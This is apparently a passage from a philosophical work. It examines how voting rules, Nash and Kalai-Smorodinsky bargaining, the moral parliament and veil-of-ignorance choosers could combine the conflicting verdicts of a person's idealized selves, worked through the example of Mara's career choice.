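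Christian Tarsney's *Normative Uncertainty and Social Choice* (2019) makes two main objections. The first is that the Borda count assumes cardinal information that a ranking doesn't contain, because it treats the step from first to second place as equal to the step from second to third. A defender can answer that equal steps are a neutral way to treat selves who provide only rankings. But Mara's selves also have strengths of preference, so this answer doesn't work for them. For the first group, the Borda count replaces gaps of 30 and 50 points with gaps of 1 point each.

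Tarsney's other objection is that the result depends on how we divide up the options. Suppose we replace music with two lives, playing jazz and playing Bach, and every self ranks jazz immediately above Bach. With five lives, a first choice earns 4 points, and jazz now beats teaching by 295 points to 290. Each self that ranks jazz above teaching now has Bach between them, which widens the gap by a point. Including Bach therefore changes the winner, even though Bach is dominated by jazz and nobody would choose it. Averaging had a similar problem when we added the life of a mercenary.

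MacAskill anticipates this and proposes to give each option a size, so that dividing an option doesn't increase its influence. We might count jazz and Bach as half a life each. If a self's score for a life is the total size of the lives below it minus the total size of the lives above it, teaching wins again by 150 to 140. But if the score counts only the lives below, jazz stays ahead by 245 to 225. The two scores always agree when all the options have the same size and no self ranks two options equally, so it isn't obvious which is the natural extension to options of different sizes. Assigning the sizes is also a problem, since nobody can say how much of the space of possible lives consists of musical ones, and Tarsney doubts that any natural way of assigning them would keep the result from depending on irrelevant facts about the situation.

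Tarsney prefers a rule that uses pairwise majorities and can return several winners. Roughly, it removes an option only if some other option beats it and does at least as well against everything else. In Mara's table, only teaching remains, and dividing music into jazz and Bach makes no difference, because teaching still beats jazz by 65 to 35. In the three-self cycle, activism, music and teaching all remain. The rule seems more trustworthy than the Borda count when a Condorcet winner exists, but it doesn't tell Mara which option to choose when her selves' majority preferences form a cycle.

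### Horne's democracy of selves

Horne considers voting as a solution for Greenie, whose idealized selves include a marine biologist, a banker and an eco-terrorist. Each self gets one vote, and Greenie should do whatever the vote selects. Horne thinks plurality voting would often end in deadlock and reflect too little of what the selves want, so rankings would be better. Actual voters find ranking many options tedious, but idealized selves know all their preferences and can rank thousands of lives at once.

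Horne expects the vote to favour moderate lives, because selves who could all tolerate the biologist would outvote the terrorist's few supporters. Horne also mentions the *median voter theorem*, by which the middle voter's favourite beats every other option if the options lie on a single line and the voters' preferences are single-peaked. Mara's table meets these conditions. Activism has 40 selves at one end and music has 35 at the other, so the middle selves belong to the third group, which favours teaching.

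But only some rules favour the centre. Plurality selects activism for Mara and a runoff selects music, because both rules ignore or eliminate a compromise that few selves rank first. The centre also depends on how the theorist counts the selves. If she splits the second group's paths, the middle self is a musician. A moderate life wins only if the selves are distributed around it. If most of Greenie's idealized selves were terrorists, the median self would be a terrorist. Horne admits that it isn't clear whether Greenie's careers can be arranged on a line from moderate to extreme.

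Horne is fairly confident that social choice theory could overcome the technical problems, but objects to the proposal for other reasons. One is that Greenie could almost never work out the result, because she would need to know the preferences of a huge number of idealized selves and combine them by a complicated rule. For most of their lives, most people would be unable to know what reasons they have.

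This doesn't count much against voting in particular. Nobody can consult even one fully informed self, and Horne accepts that a theory of what makes something a reason need not also be a method for making decisions. Voting adds little complication, since we can quickly work out the Borda count by hand once we have the rankings of Mara's 100 selves. The hard part is finding out what the selves want, and every account that appeals to several of them has that problem. People can also sometimes guess roughly what a vote would favour, since a life that appeals to many sides of someone's character will probably do well.

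Horne's other objection is that the selves' joint verdict may not motivate the person. Many people become subjectivists because they think a person's reasons must be able to move her. Suppose Mara learns that teaching won the Borda count because some selves wanted her to help poor children and others wanted her to run a school orchestra. She might understand all this and remain unmoved without being irrational. The selves' reasons may even contradict each other, which seems to weaken the authority of their joint verdict.

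This objection is more serious, although Horne doesn't consider it decisive. How serious it is depends on the margin of victory. When all of Mara's selves reject swindling, she can follow the reasoning of whichever self she finds most sympathetic and she will reject swindling too. When 60 selves prefer music to activism and 40 don't, she may sympathize with the 40. Then only respect for the vote itself could move her to choose music, and she may have none. A subjectivist could require idealized selves to care about reaching a fair agreement with one another, but this would add a value that the actual Mara might not share.

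### Voting on reasons or on conclusions

A theorist who has chosen a voting rule must still decide what the selves will vote on. In *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, Pettit considers a group whose members agree that they should accept a conclusion if and only if they accept certain premises. They could each vote on the conclusion, or vote on the premises and let the conclusion follow.

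These methods can give opposite results. Suppose three of Mara's selves agree that she should give up music for activism if and only if two conditions hold: justice matters more to her than music, and activism is a good way for her to pursue justice.

| Self | Justice matters more to her than music | Activism is a good way for her to pursue justice | She should give up music for activism |
|---|---|---|---|
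| Self 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Self 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Self 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of the selves accepts each premise, but a majority rejects the conclusion. If the selves vote on the premises, Mara becomes an activist even though two of them oppose it. If they vote on the conclusion, she stays with music even though a majority rejects each reason she could give for staying.

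The conflict resembles the case of Maura and Noni, who both wanted to see *Washington* although their averaged beliefs and values favoured staying at home. Pettigrew gave their reasons priority over their shared preference. Adler thinks a theory based on idealized advisors should combine the advisors' preferences, because these, rather than their judgments, constitute the moral facts. That view favours voting on the conclusion. But Horne's worry about motivation favours voting on the premises, since Mara would then at least have an argument she could follow from beginning to end.

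The result of voting on the premises also depends on how we divide them. Suppose we replace the two premises with the single question of whether activism is a good way for Mara to pursue something that matters more to her than music. Only Self 1 says yes, so the conflict disappears and Mara stays with music.

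## Negotiation among the selves

In a negotiation, unlike a vote, Mara's selves can give way on one question in return for support on another. Suppose Mara must also decide whether to live in a city or near her parents. Her activist selves slightly prefer the city but care far more about her career, while her musical selves care most about her living near her parents. If the activists give way on where she lives and the musicians give way on her career, each camp gets what it cares about most, whereas two separate votes would let the larger camp decide both.

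A party to a negotiation can also refuse to agree, whereas a voter who loses has to accept the result. If the parties don't agree, they get the *fallback*, which bargaining theorists call the disagreement point. Nobody has a reason to accept less than the fallback would give her, so the result depends on the fallback.

### Nash's solution and a rival

Several agreements may leave everyone better off than the fallback, and a theory of bargaining has to select one. The mathematician John Nash proposed the standard solution in 1950. For each option, including lotteries, he subtracts each party's fallback utility from her utility for the option. He then multiplies these gains together and selects the option with the largest product. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use a weighted version, which selects the option that maximizes

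(*u*₁ − *d*₁)ᵖ¹ × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)ᵖ² × … × (*u*ₙ − *d*ₙ)ᵖⁿ.

Here *u* is a party's utility for the option, *d* is her utility for the fallback, and the exponent *p* is her weight. An option that leaves anyone barely better off than the fallback tends to score low, because one factor in the product is close to zero.

Nash showed that only his unweighted solution satisfies four axioms:

- *Efficiency*: no available option is better for one party and at least as good for the others.
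- *Symmetry*: parties in interchangeable positions gain equally.
- *Scale invariance*: changing the unit or zero point of one party's utilities doesn't change which option wins.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: if some of the losing options become unavailable and the fallback stays the same, the same option wins.

The weighted version gives up symmetry so that some parties can count for more than others. It keeps scale invariance, which is its main advantage for Mara. If we multiply the first group's utilities by 5, every option's product grows by the same factor, so the winner stays the same and the selves don't need a common scale. The last axiom keeps preferences fixed and removes options, unlike the Arrow condition with nearly the same name, which compares profiles in which the voters have different preferences.

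Critics have questioned the last axiom since the 1950s, arguing that a party may reasonably demand less when the best result she could hope for gets worse. In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced it with *monotonicity*, which requires, roughly, that a party not end up with less when new options increase the most she could get for each amount the other party might demand. With two parties, their solution gives each the same fraction of the largest gain she could hope for.

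To see the difference, we can leave out Mara's third group and treat the other two as parties with equal power, who get swindling if they don't agree. Nash's solution is teaching, because its product of 70 × 60 = 4,200 is higher than 2,000 for music and 1,000 for activism. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution is a lottery with an 8/9 chance of teaching and a 1/9 chance of music, which is worth 64.4 to each party. If activism becomes unavailable, Nash's solution is still teaching, but Kalai and Smorodinsky's raises the chance of music from 11 to 36 per cent, because the first group can no longer get more than 70.

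That seems hard to justify in Mara's case. Neither group has changed its mind about teaching or music, and it is unclear why an activist self should concede more because Mara can't be an activist. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat Nash's axiom as open to dispute, but they find a weaker condition compelling, namely that removing dominated options should make no difference.

### The fallback decides Mara's case

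Suppose all 100 selves negotiate about Mara's career, each group's weight is its share of the selves, and she becomes a swindler if they fail to agree. Every self gives swindling a utility of 0, so the gains are the utilities in the original table. The weighted product is 72.5 for teaching, 41.8 for music and 29.9 for activism, and no lottery has a higher product than teaching.

If failing to agree means drawing a self at random, teaching is still the answer. Every group prefers it to the draw, and no lottery has a larger product. But if failing to agree means that the largest group gets its way, the first group gets activism, which it values at 100. It would lose from any other agreement, so it refuses them all.

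| If negotiation fails | First group's fallback | Second group's fallback | Third group's fallback | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara becomes a swindler | 0 | 0 | 0 | Teaching |
| Mara draws a self at random | 64.5 | 54 | 47 | Teaching |
| The largest group gets its way | 100 | 10 | 20 | Activism |
| Mara remains a musician | 20 | 100 | 40 | Music |

In a wage dispute, the fallback is a matter of fact, such as a strike. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, who apply bargaining to conflicts between moral theories, admit that theories have no such fallback, because the bargaining is only a metaphor. They suggest several fallbacks that could be used instead. One gives each party the lowest utility it gets from any available option, which for Mara's groups is what swindling gives them. Another is based only on the undominated options and gives her three groups utilities of 20, 10 and 20. A third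 is the random draw. Bargaining from any of these three leads to teaching.

They also suggest a fallback from outside the negotiation, such as doing nothing. For Mara, that might mean staying in her current career. If she is a musician, the second group already has its favourite career, so it refuses to change. Her past choices then determine the outcome, just as the committee's past choices did when it traded pizzas only by unanimous consent.

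The number of selves also affects the outcome. If the theorist splits each of the second group's paths in two, that group prefers the random draw to teaching. The weighted Nash solution is then a lottery with about a 73 per cent chance of teaching and 27 per cent of music.

The outcome of a bargain, unlike that of a vote, depends on how good a compromise is. When the first group gave teaching a score of 21 and the second gave it 11, teaching still won the Borda count and every two-way vote. But with swindling as the fallback, the Nash solution is a lottery with a 38 per cent chance of activism and a 62 per cent chance of music, instead of teaching.

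Bargaining also adds little when no compromise is available. Suppose Mara can choose only activism or music and only the first two groups exist. If each group's fallback is the life it likes less, the weighted Nash solution is the same as the random draw, with a 53 per cent chance of activism. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that this holds for any two parties who disagree about two options, when each party's fallback is the option it likes less.

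### The moral parliament

Philosophers have mostly studied this kind of negotiation for a person who is unsure which moral theory is true. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, proposed that she imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to her confidence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and she does what they decide. In his example, someone with 90 per cent confidence in egoism and 10 per cent in utilitarianism might live selfishly but donate part of her income to research on threats to humanity's survival. The utilitarian delegates care about that research far more than the egoists care about the money, so they trade their influence on everything else for the donation.

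A majority in an ordinary parliament would have no need to trade. Bostrom's solution is for the delegates to believe that an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Under that rule, even a few votes for an option that the majority hates give it some chance of winning, so the majority has a reason to offer those voters something better. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins. Bostrom credits the idea to joint work with Toby Ord, who later developed it with Newberry in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021), where they call the rule that the delegates believe in *proportional chances voting*.

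Newberry and Ord illustrate this with Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40 per cent confidence in a theory that counts only human welfare and favours the pie, 30 per cent in one that also counts pigs but not clams, 10 per cent in one that counts all animals, and 20 per cent in a ban on pork. The linguine is permissible on theories that together have 50 per cent of her confidence, and the curry on theories with only 30 per cent. Newberry and Ord still expect the parliament to choose the curry, because no delegates strongly object to it and many strongly object to another dish.

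Without bargaining, proportional chances voting would give Mara the same odds as a random draw. Her delegates all prefer teaching to those odds, so they have a reason to agree on it. But as with the draw, some delegates would gain by breaking the agreement. If delegates can't bind themselves and each votes for her favourite, activism wins with 40 votes. So the pretence about the voting rule helps Mara only if her delegates can make binding agreements.

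Idealized selves are also harder to keep ignorant than the delegates of moral theories. Because those delegates are imaginary, Newberry and Ord can stipulate that they are mistaken about the rule. But if Mara's selves have full information, they know how the parliament works. A theorist could have them send ignorant delegates, though it would be odd for a theory that relies on informed preferences to get its final answer from people who have been misled.

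The seats also represent different things. In Bostrom's example, utilitarianism gets a tenth of the delegates because the person thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of being true, whereas Mara's activist selves get 40 seats because the theorist counted 40 of them. Someone unsure about morality can defend compromise as a precaution against following a false theory. Mara's selves aren't rival guesses about an independent truth, so her compromise needs another defence, such as that each self has an equal claim to be heard.

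### Bargaining compared with averaging

The main alternative to bargaining in the debate about moral uncertainty is *maximizing expected choiceworthiness*, which averages the values that different theories assign to each option, weighted by the person's confidence in each theory. This becomes the averaging method when applied to selves instead of theories, and it needs a common scale. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that the weighted Nash solution also uses an average, but of the logarithms of the gains. Raising a party's gain from 5 to 10 therefore counts for as much as raising it from 50 to 100, which favours options that give everyone a reasonable gain.

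Newberry and Ord regard this tendency to compromise as an advantage of the parliament. Suppose Mara's first two groups must choose among activism, music, and a part-time life, and that the part-time life is worth 50 to the first group and 45 to the second. No choice of scales or weights would give the part-time life the highest average. A parliament might well choose it, since activism is worth only 10 to the second group and music only 20 to the first. But a coin toss between activism and music is worth 60 to the first group and 55 to the second, so both would prefer the toss. So the part-time life is attractive only if there is something wrong with leaving Mara's career to chance.

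Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise a related worry with the example of a donor, James, who can't decide between fighting poverty and helping animals and wants to split his money between them. The Nash solution can support a split even when averaging would send all the money to one cause. But it equally supports tossing a suitably weighted coin and giving everything to the winner, because each theory's expected utility is the same as under the split. They doubt that people who want to split their donations would be happy with the coin toss. If they are right, the Nash solution doesn't explain the appeal of compromise.

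Their other objection is that the answer can depend on whether the parties negotiate over several decisions at once or one at a time. Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to homeless people or to efforts to prevent human extinction. She has equal confidence in two theories. A utilitarian theory slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours giving the money to extinction prevention. A common-sense theory strongly opposes the killing and slightly favours helping the homeless.

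If the theories bargain over each choice separately, the Nash solution is to toss a fair coin for each. On Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's numbers, which run from −10 to 10, the two tosses together have an expected value of 0 for both theories. If the theories bargain over the choices together, Jenny lets the two die and funds the work on extinction, a combination worth 9 on both theories. People can't consider all their decisions at once, and any smaller grouping seems arbitrary. Newberry and Ord accept that their parliament has the same problem, and that separate decisions can produce a sequence that every theory ranks below some other sequence.

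This matters less to an idealizing subjectivist, who wants to know what makes a life good for Mara, not to give her a method for making decisions. Her selves could bargain once over her whole life, however complicated that would be. But the fallback would then have to cover her whole life too, which makes it even harder to say what it should be.

In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was worse than at least one version of maximizing expected choiceworthiness. The later journal version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, leaves the comparison open.

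Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, explores a view on which each theory's representative receives a share of the person's resources to bargain with, in proportion to the person's confidence in that theory. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, consider dividing donations in the same proportions, and note that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way.

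This suggests a natural fallback in which each party spends its own share. It works well for money but less well for deciding how to live. Mara could give 40 per cent of her working time to activism, 35 per cent to music and 25 per cent to teaching, but all her selves might think this a miserable way to live. If each values it at 15, the Nash solution is teaching again. The division gives every group something, but the shares still depend on how the theorist counts the selves.

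### Copies who argue and trade

Carlsmith cites a more ambitious picture from the researcher Luke Muehlhauser, in which a person runs a great many copies of herself. The copies argue with each other and with other people, set up markets, vote, trade and bet. Carlsmith objects that people who describe such procedures rarely specify the rules. He also doubts that anyone could show one set of rules to be best without relying on values that are in question.

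The picture also combines trading, arguing and betting, which serve different purposes. An activist copy who trades may accept teaching while still thinking activism better, but if she argues with the other copies, she may come to think that teaching is better. Trading combines the verdicts the copies already have, whereas arguing replaces them with new ones. Arguing is therefore a further stage of idealization rather than a way to aggregate verdicts. Betting helps people with different beliefs work out the odds, so copies who already knew all the facts would have little to bet on.

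If the copies argued with each other and all ended up agreeing, aggregation might be unnecessary. But if reflection is path-dependent, the result may depend on who speaks first and which copies talk to each other. For example, an activist who meets a persuasive musician early on may be won over before becoming able to persuade the musician. Different possible debates would then have different results, and the theorist would still have to combine those results.

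More reflection may even increase the disagreement. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* uses the analogy of people who start walking from the same spot. If each walks 10 metres in any direction, they remain close together, but after 100 miles even small differences in direction will leave them far apart. Copies of one person also start from the same spot, and the amount of reflection the picture allows them resembles the longer walk. Unlike walkers who never meet, the copies could be pulled back together by arguing with each other. But they might also agree because of pressure to conform or one copy's skill as a speaker, and the theorist would need to exclude those influences without simply favouring the conclusion she likes.

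### Threats

Parties can also gain in a negotiation by making failure worse for the others. Suppose Mara could again become a mercenary, a life that the first and third groups value at −200 and the second group values at 0, the same as swindling. Swindling is the fallback until the second group threatens to make Mara a mercenary unless the others agree to its terms. The second group would lose nothing by carrying out the threat, but the threat lowers the value of the fallback for the others from 0 to −200.

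The weighted Nash product is now 170.6 for music and 163.7 for teaching, so the selves choose music if they can agree only on a definite life. If they can agree on a lottery, they give music an 86 per cent chance and teaching a 14 per cent chance. The second group does better only because it minds the mercenary life less than the others do, which is no reason to think that music is better for Mara.

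The same thing can happen without a threat. If the fallback gives each group the lowest utility it gets from any available life, adding the mercenary lowers the fallback in exactly the same way. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see this as a reason to consider only undominated options when setting the fallback. That would exclude the mercenary, and teaching would win again.

Threats are less effective when carrying them out would harm the group that makes them. Under proportional chances voting, the second group could threaten to cast its 35 votes for the mercenary life. If it did, and the other selves voted for their favourites, its expected utility would fall from 54 to 19. Even if the others believed the threat, the Nash solution would still be teaching, although only narrowly.

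A theorist could forbid threats, but she would have to distinguish them from ordinary refusals. A self who rejects teaching because she prefers the fallback isn't threatening anyone. One test is whether a self would still want to do something if doing it didn't affect what the others agreed to. The musical selves fail this test, because their only interest in Mara becoming a mercenary is to put pressure on the other groups. Forbidding such threats seems reasonable, but that judgment is about fair negotiation and doesn't follow from the selves' preferences about careers.

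### Why a hypothetical bargain would bind anyone

Even without threats, the parties to a bargain need some reason to keep it. Sebo (2014) argues in *The Just Soul* that one person's day self and night self can be in the *circumstances of justice*, roughly the conditions in which parties with conflicting aims need fair terms for living together. He thinks this can be true even if the two are physically and psychologically continuous, and that it affects when one may restrict the other's choices. The two selves share a body and a bank account, and each has to live with what the other does, so each can gain from an agreement and lose if the other breaks it.

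Mara's idealized selves have no such relationship. An activist self and a musical self never exist together, cannot help, harm or punish each other, and have made no promises. In a real negotiation, the activist selves would accept teaching because the others could otherwise keep them from getting activism. But no musical self can stop Mara from becoming an activist, so the activist selves gain nothing by accepting teaching.

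A theorist can reply that the selves don't need to keep the bargain, because it is only a model of how their verdicts combine. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt take a similar view of bargaining between moral theories, and they propose selecting whichever fallback makes the model give satisfactory results. People who are unsure about morality can test those results against their judgments about particular cases. This is harder for an idealizing subjectivist, because the model is supposed to determine what is good for Mara. A subjectivist who chooses swindling as the fallback because it leads to teaching must already have some reason to think that teaching is the right answer.

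## Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

A person behind a *veil of ignorance* chooses for a whole group before learning which member she will be. The parties to a negotiation hold out for better terms because each knows what she wants and what she would lose if the talks failed, but someone who didn't know which party she was would have no side to favour and nobody to threaten. In Mara's case, the chooser would see the utilities of all 100 selves and have to pick one of the four lives without knowing which self she was.

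### Harsanyi's observer and Rawls's parties

John Harsanyi introduced one version of this chooser, the *impartial observer*, in *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking* (1953), two years before his aggregation theorem. As Heath (1988) explains, the observer has an equal chance of taking the place of any member of society, and she must judge each place by the utility function of the person in it. When she judges an opera lover's place, her own dislike of opera doesn't count. Harsanyi also assumes that she maximizes expected utility, and Quiggin's *Expected utility* (2002) traces Harsanyi's utilitarian conclusion to this assumption.

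Mara's observer has a 40, 35 and 25 per cent chance of being in the first, second and third groups respectively. Her expected utilities are therefore the averages we already have, and she chooses teaching. The veil also gives every self the same weight, because she has an equal chance of being each one, whereas the aggregation theorem does not specify the weights.

In John Rawls's version, the *original position* of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), people choose principles for their society without knowing their class, talents or aims in life. *Veils and Cloaks of Ignorance* (2014) notes that he makes them rationally self-interested rather than altruistic. They also have no probabilities for the positions they might occupy, and Rawls argues that they would protect themselves against the worst one. Under the *maximin* rule, a chooser takes the option whose worst result is best.

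Munoz-Dardé, in *Equality & Justification*, objects that people often misrepresent Rawls's conclusion as one that rational choice theory requires. Maximin leaves out much of his argument, but it is the part we can apply to Mara's table. The table below compares the two rules on her original scales and with the first group's numbers multiplied by 5.

| Life | Expected utility, original scales | Worst-placed self, original scales | Expected utility, first group × 5 | Worst-placed self, first group × 5 |
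|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activism | 48.5 | 10 | 208.5 | 10 |
| Music | 53 | 20 | 85 | 40 |
| Teaching | 74 | 60 | 186 | 60 |
| Swindling | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both rules choose teaching on the original scales. After the change, expected utility chooses activism, but maximin still chooses teaching because no self gives it less than 60.

Maximin is also sensitive to some changes of scale. If we divide the first group's original numbers by 10, its selves give activism 10, teaching 7 and music 2. Activism now has the highest minimum score, 10 compared with 7 for teaching, so the activist selves get their way because they care less about everything. Moving a scale's zero point can have the same effect. If we subtract 70 from all of the first group's original numbers, teaching still has the highest average, but maximin switches to activism. This happens because maximin depends on comparisons of how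 well off different selves are.

Maximin has the advantage of ignoring how many selves each group contains, so splitting the second group's paths doesn't change its choice. But its choice depends heavily on which selves are in the profile. Suppose we add one self who gives swindling 100, activism 80, music 50 and teaching 0. Teaching's average only falls from 74 to 73.3, yet maximin now chooses music.

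### How cautious the chooser should be

Many attitudes to risk lie between Harsanyi's and Rawls's. Lara Buchak explores some of them in *Taking risks behind the veil of ignorance* (2017), where she argues that a plausible principle about risk gives extra weight to people who are worse off. In her theory, a cautious person can give a possible gain less weight than its probability.

To calculate an ordinary expected utility, we can start with the worst result and add each possible improvement, multiplied by the chance of doing at least that well. With the first group's numbers multiplied by 5, activism is worth

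10 + 0.65 × 10 + 0.40 × 480 = 208.5.

A cautious chooser might square the probabilities. Activism is then worth about 91 and teaching about 117, so she chooses teaching. She has the same information about the selves as Harsanyi's observer and the same odds of being each one, and they disagree only about how much a 40 per cent chance of a large gain is worth.

In *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, Weithman rejects Buchak's hypothesis about risk. Weithman also rejects an assumption she shares with Harsanyi, that people behind the veil should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone. That assumption is doubtful in Mara's case too, because the chooser's decision still depends on how many selves the theorist counts.

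It is also unclear what Mara's chooser would be cautious about. Someone in Rawls's original position may turn out to be poor and have to live in poverty. But if Mara's chooser picks activism and turns out to be a musical self, it is the actual Mara who has to live as an activist, and she is the same person whichever self the chooser turns out to be. The chooser risks only disapproving of the life she picked, which seems a weaker reason to insist on protection against the worst result.

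Johan Gustafsson argues that the people in Rawls's original position would not choose the difference principle, which permits inequalities only if they benefit the worst off. *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness* replies that his models beg the question by assuming that standards of individual rationality also apply to collective choices. This objection, like Buchanan's complaint about Arrow, has less force in Mara's case because her selves are all versions of one person.

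The selves may also differ in their attitudes to risk. Grant, Kajii and colleagues distinguish a lottery over who the observer will be from a lottery over what will happen. They show that an observer who must be indifferent between the two has to ignore both fairness and people's different attitudes to risk. Ignoring fairness may be acceptable here, because hypothetical selves can't suffer from unfairness. Ignoring their attitudes to risk is harder to defend, because those attitudes survived idealization. For example, Mara's musical self might be happy to gamble on her future, while her activist self might hate to.

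### What the veil has to hide

Rawls hides people's aims in life from them, so they need some other basis for their choice. He gives them a list of *primary goods*, such as liberties, opportunities and income, which people are supposed to want whatever else they want. Kis, in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, calls it awkward to remove the features that would keep people from agreeing.

A veil of ignorance is especially awkward in Mara's case, because a chooser who knows nothing about the selves' values can't tell whether music matters more than justice. The chooser could pick the life with the most primary goods, but if swindling paid best and Mara was unlikely to get caught, that might be swindling, the one life that all 100 selves reject. A theorist could give the chooser a better list of goods, but then the list would determine which life Mara should lead, whereas idealizing subjectivism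 leaves that to Mara's own attitudes.

The disagreement among the idealized selves remains if the chooser behind the veil keeps her values. Muldoon, Lisciandra and colleagues (2014), in *Disagreement behind the veil of ignorance*, distinguish *interested* disagreement, which comes from people's own stakes in the outcome, from *disinterested* disagreement, which doesn't. Two heirs who quarrel over a house have an interested disagreement, and a veil may end it, since neither would know which heir she was. But if two judges with no stake in a prize favour different novels, their disagreement is disinterested, and hiding their identities wouldn't help.

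Mara's selves are like the judges. A musical self favours music because she thinks it is the best life for the actual Mara, not because she herself will get to play. So these selves don't have the bias that the veil is meant to remove.

Muldoon and colleagues argue that disinterested disagreements have a different structure behind the veil and that *consensus models* are a good way to resolve them. In the best-known model, by Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner, each person assigns a weight to everyone's opinion, including her own, and replaces her opinion with the weighted average. The group repeats this with the new opinions, and under fairly mild conditions everyone ends up agreeing.

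Suppose an activist self gives 90 per cent weight to her own utilities and 10 per cent to a musical self's, while the musical self gives 70 per cent to her own and 30 per cent to the activist self's. After one round of averaging, the activist self's utility for activism falls from 100 to 91, and the musical self's rises from 10 to 37. If they keep using the same weights, they eventually agree on 77.5 for activism, 67.5 for teaching and 40 for music. If each had given the other the same weight, they would have agreed on 65 for teaching, 60 for music and 55 for activism. The activist self gets three quarters of the influence only because she gives less weight to the other self's utilities.

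This is averaging with weights that the selves supply, so it still needs a common scale. It does answer the earlier complaint that nobody holds the combined view, because each self ends up holding it. But the selves need a reason to give each other any weight. A judge might defer to another judge with better taste because she thinks the other is more likely to get something right. An activist self who knows everything a musical self knows, and who believes there is no independent fact about Mara's good, could reasonably give the musical self no weight.

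*Veiled Disagreement* proposes a veil for disputes about what to believe. It hides only which position is one's own, so people can still consider every detail of the dispute as they compare how reliable each side is. This works if the question has a correct answer. Mara's chooser could look at all the selves' values without knowing which were her own, but she would have nothing to test them against. She would have to follow Harsanyi and judge each self's situation by that self's values, then find some way to compare the results.

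### Preferences about being someone else

Harsanyi's observer makes this comparison with *extended preferences*, or preferences about being a particular person with that person's tastes. In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) describe Makena, who prefers meat, and Laurence, who prefers fish. We can't tell from their ordinary preferences who would enjoy dinner more. But Makena may prefer being Makena and eating meat to being Laurence, with his tastes, and eating fish. A complete ranking of such alternatives compares different people's situations, and preferences among lotteries over them provide a common unit.

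One might doubt whether Makena can prefer to be Laurence, since she couldn't possibly be him. Alex Voorhoeve suggests imagining that she has forgotten who she is and asking which of the two she would rather turn out to be. Greaves and Lederman think the amnesia is unnecessary. A sick woman can prefer to be cured even if she knows she won't be, and Makena can likewise have preferences about being someone else while knowing who she is.

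Harsanyi thought that everyone has the same extended preferences, in which case any observer would give the same answer. He granted that one person may prefer a life of adventure, with a taste for adventure, to a quiet life with a taste for quiet, while another prefers the reverse. But he held that they disagree only because the descriptions of the lives omit what caused those tastes. He expected everyone to rank the two lives alike once the descriptions included the causes, such as genes and upbringing.

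Broome (1998) argues in *Extended preferences* that preferences of this kind can't support comparisons between people. In his example, Olga values understanding more than money and prefers an academic's life to a banker's, while Neil values money more and prefers the banker's life. Their upbringings may explain the difference, and we can add those upbringings to the descriptions of the two lives. But reading about a banker's upbringing doesn't give it to Olga, and she still prefers the academic's life, upbringing included. Broome says Harsanyi confuses the causes of a preference with its objects. This seems right, and Greaves and Lederman agree, adding that full information and ordinary standards of rationality wouldn't remove the difference either.

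Mara's selves could disagree in the same way. Suppose an activist self and a musical self each take a turn as the impartial observer. Each accepts the other's ranking of the four lives, treats every self as equally likely, and maximizes expected utility. The activist self might still think that the difference between a good and a bad result matters five times as much for a self in the first group as for one in the second, and so recommend activism. The musical self might think the reverse and recommend music.

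Combining the selves' extended preferences, which seems natural, is another aggregation problem. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, consider applying Adler's Unanimity Rule to idealized extended preferences. A single person who thought education made a life worse could then prevent a life with more education from being ranked above an otherwise similar life with less. In a population of any size, almost every pair of situations would be incomparable. Greaves and Lederman prove that a wide range of rules have this defect, and recommend looking for rules that violate the Independence condition, as the Borda count does.

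Respecting unanimous extended preferences can even produce a circle. Suppose Olga and Neil each want a big house more than a small one. Suppose also that everyone, including the two of them, would rather be Olga in a small house than Neil in a big one, and would rather be Neil in a small house than Olga in a big one. Each person's ranking can be consistent, provided that Olga and Neil each think the other would be better off in a small house. But consider what follows if we respect both their preferences about their own lives and everyone's unanimous preferences:

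- Olga is better off in a big house than in a small one, because she prefers it.
- Olga in a small house is better off than Neil in a big one, because everyone agrees.
- Neil is better off in a big house than in a small one, because he prefers it.
- Neil in a small house is better off than Olga in a big one, because everyone agrees.

So Olga in a big house is better off than herself. Harsanyi would avoid this result by requiring everyone to accept Olga's ranking of Olga's situations and Neil's ranking of Neil's. Greaves and Lederman reply that the usual standards of information and rationality don't support that requirement, and that Olga can fully understand Neil's preferences without sharing them.

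### The chooser as one more idealized self

The impartial observer is another idealized self, because she is a hypothetical version of Mara, improved in a stated way so that her verdict can have authority. A theorist who introduces her to settle a disagreement among 100 idealized selves has to specify what this 101st self is like, and the observer's verdict depends on how the theorist does so.

The theorist must specify at least what odds the chooser gives to being each self, how she feels about risk, what she knows, and how she compares one self's gains with another's. If the first group's numbers are multiplied by 5, a theorist who likes teaching can get the chooser to pick it by making her cautious. Mara's selves could specify the chooser instead, but on these scales the activist selves would want her to maximize expected utility and the others would want her to be cautious.

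The theorist could also give the chooser the actual Mara's attitude to risk. That attitude is Mara's own, but she may be careful with money and reckless in love, and idealization is supposed to resolve such conflicts. If idealization could resolve this one in several ways, there would be several choosers, each with a different attitude to risk.

Another difficulty is that the veil takes information away, whereas idealization usually adds it. A theorist therefore has to explain why a self who knows less should overrule selves who know more. In a dispute about taxes, the explanation is that people who know their own incomes will favour themselves. But Mara's selves all care about the same woman, so the chooser would have no selfish reason to favour any life even if she knew which self she was.

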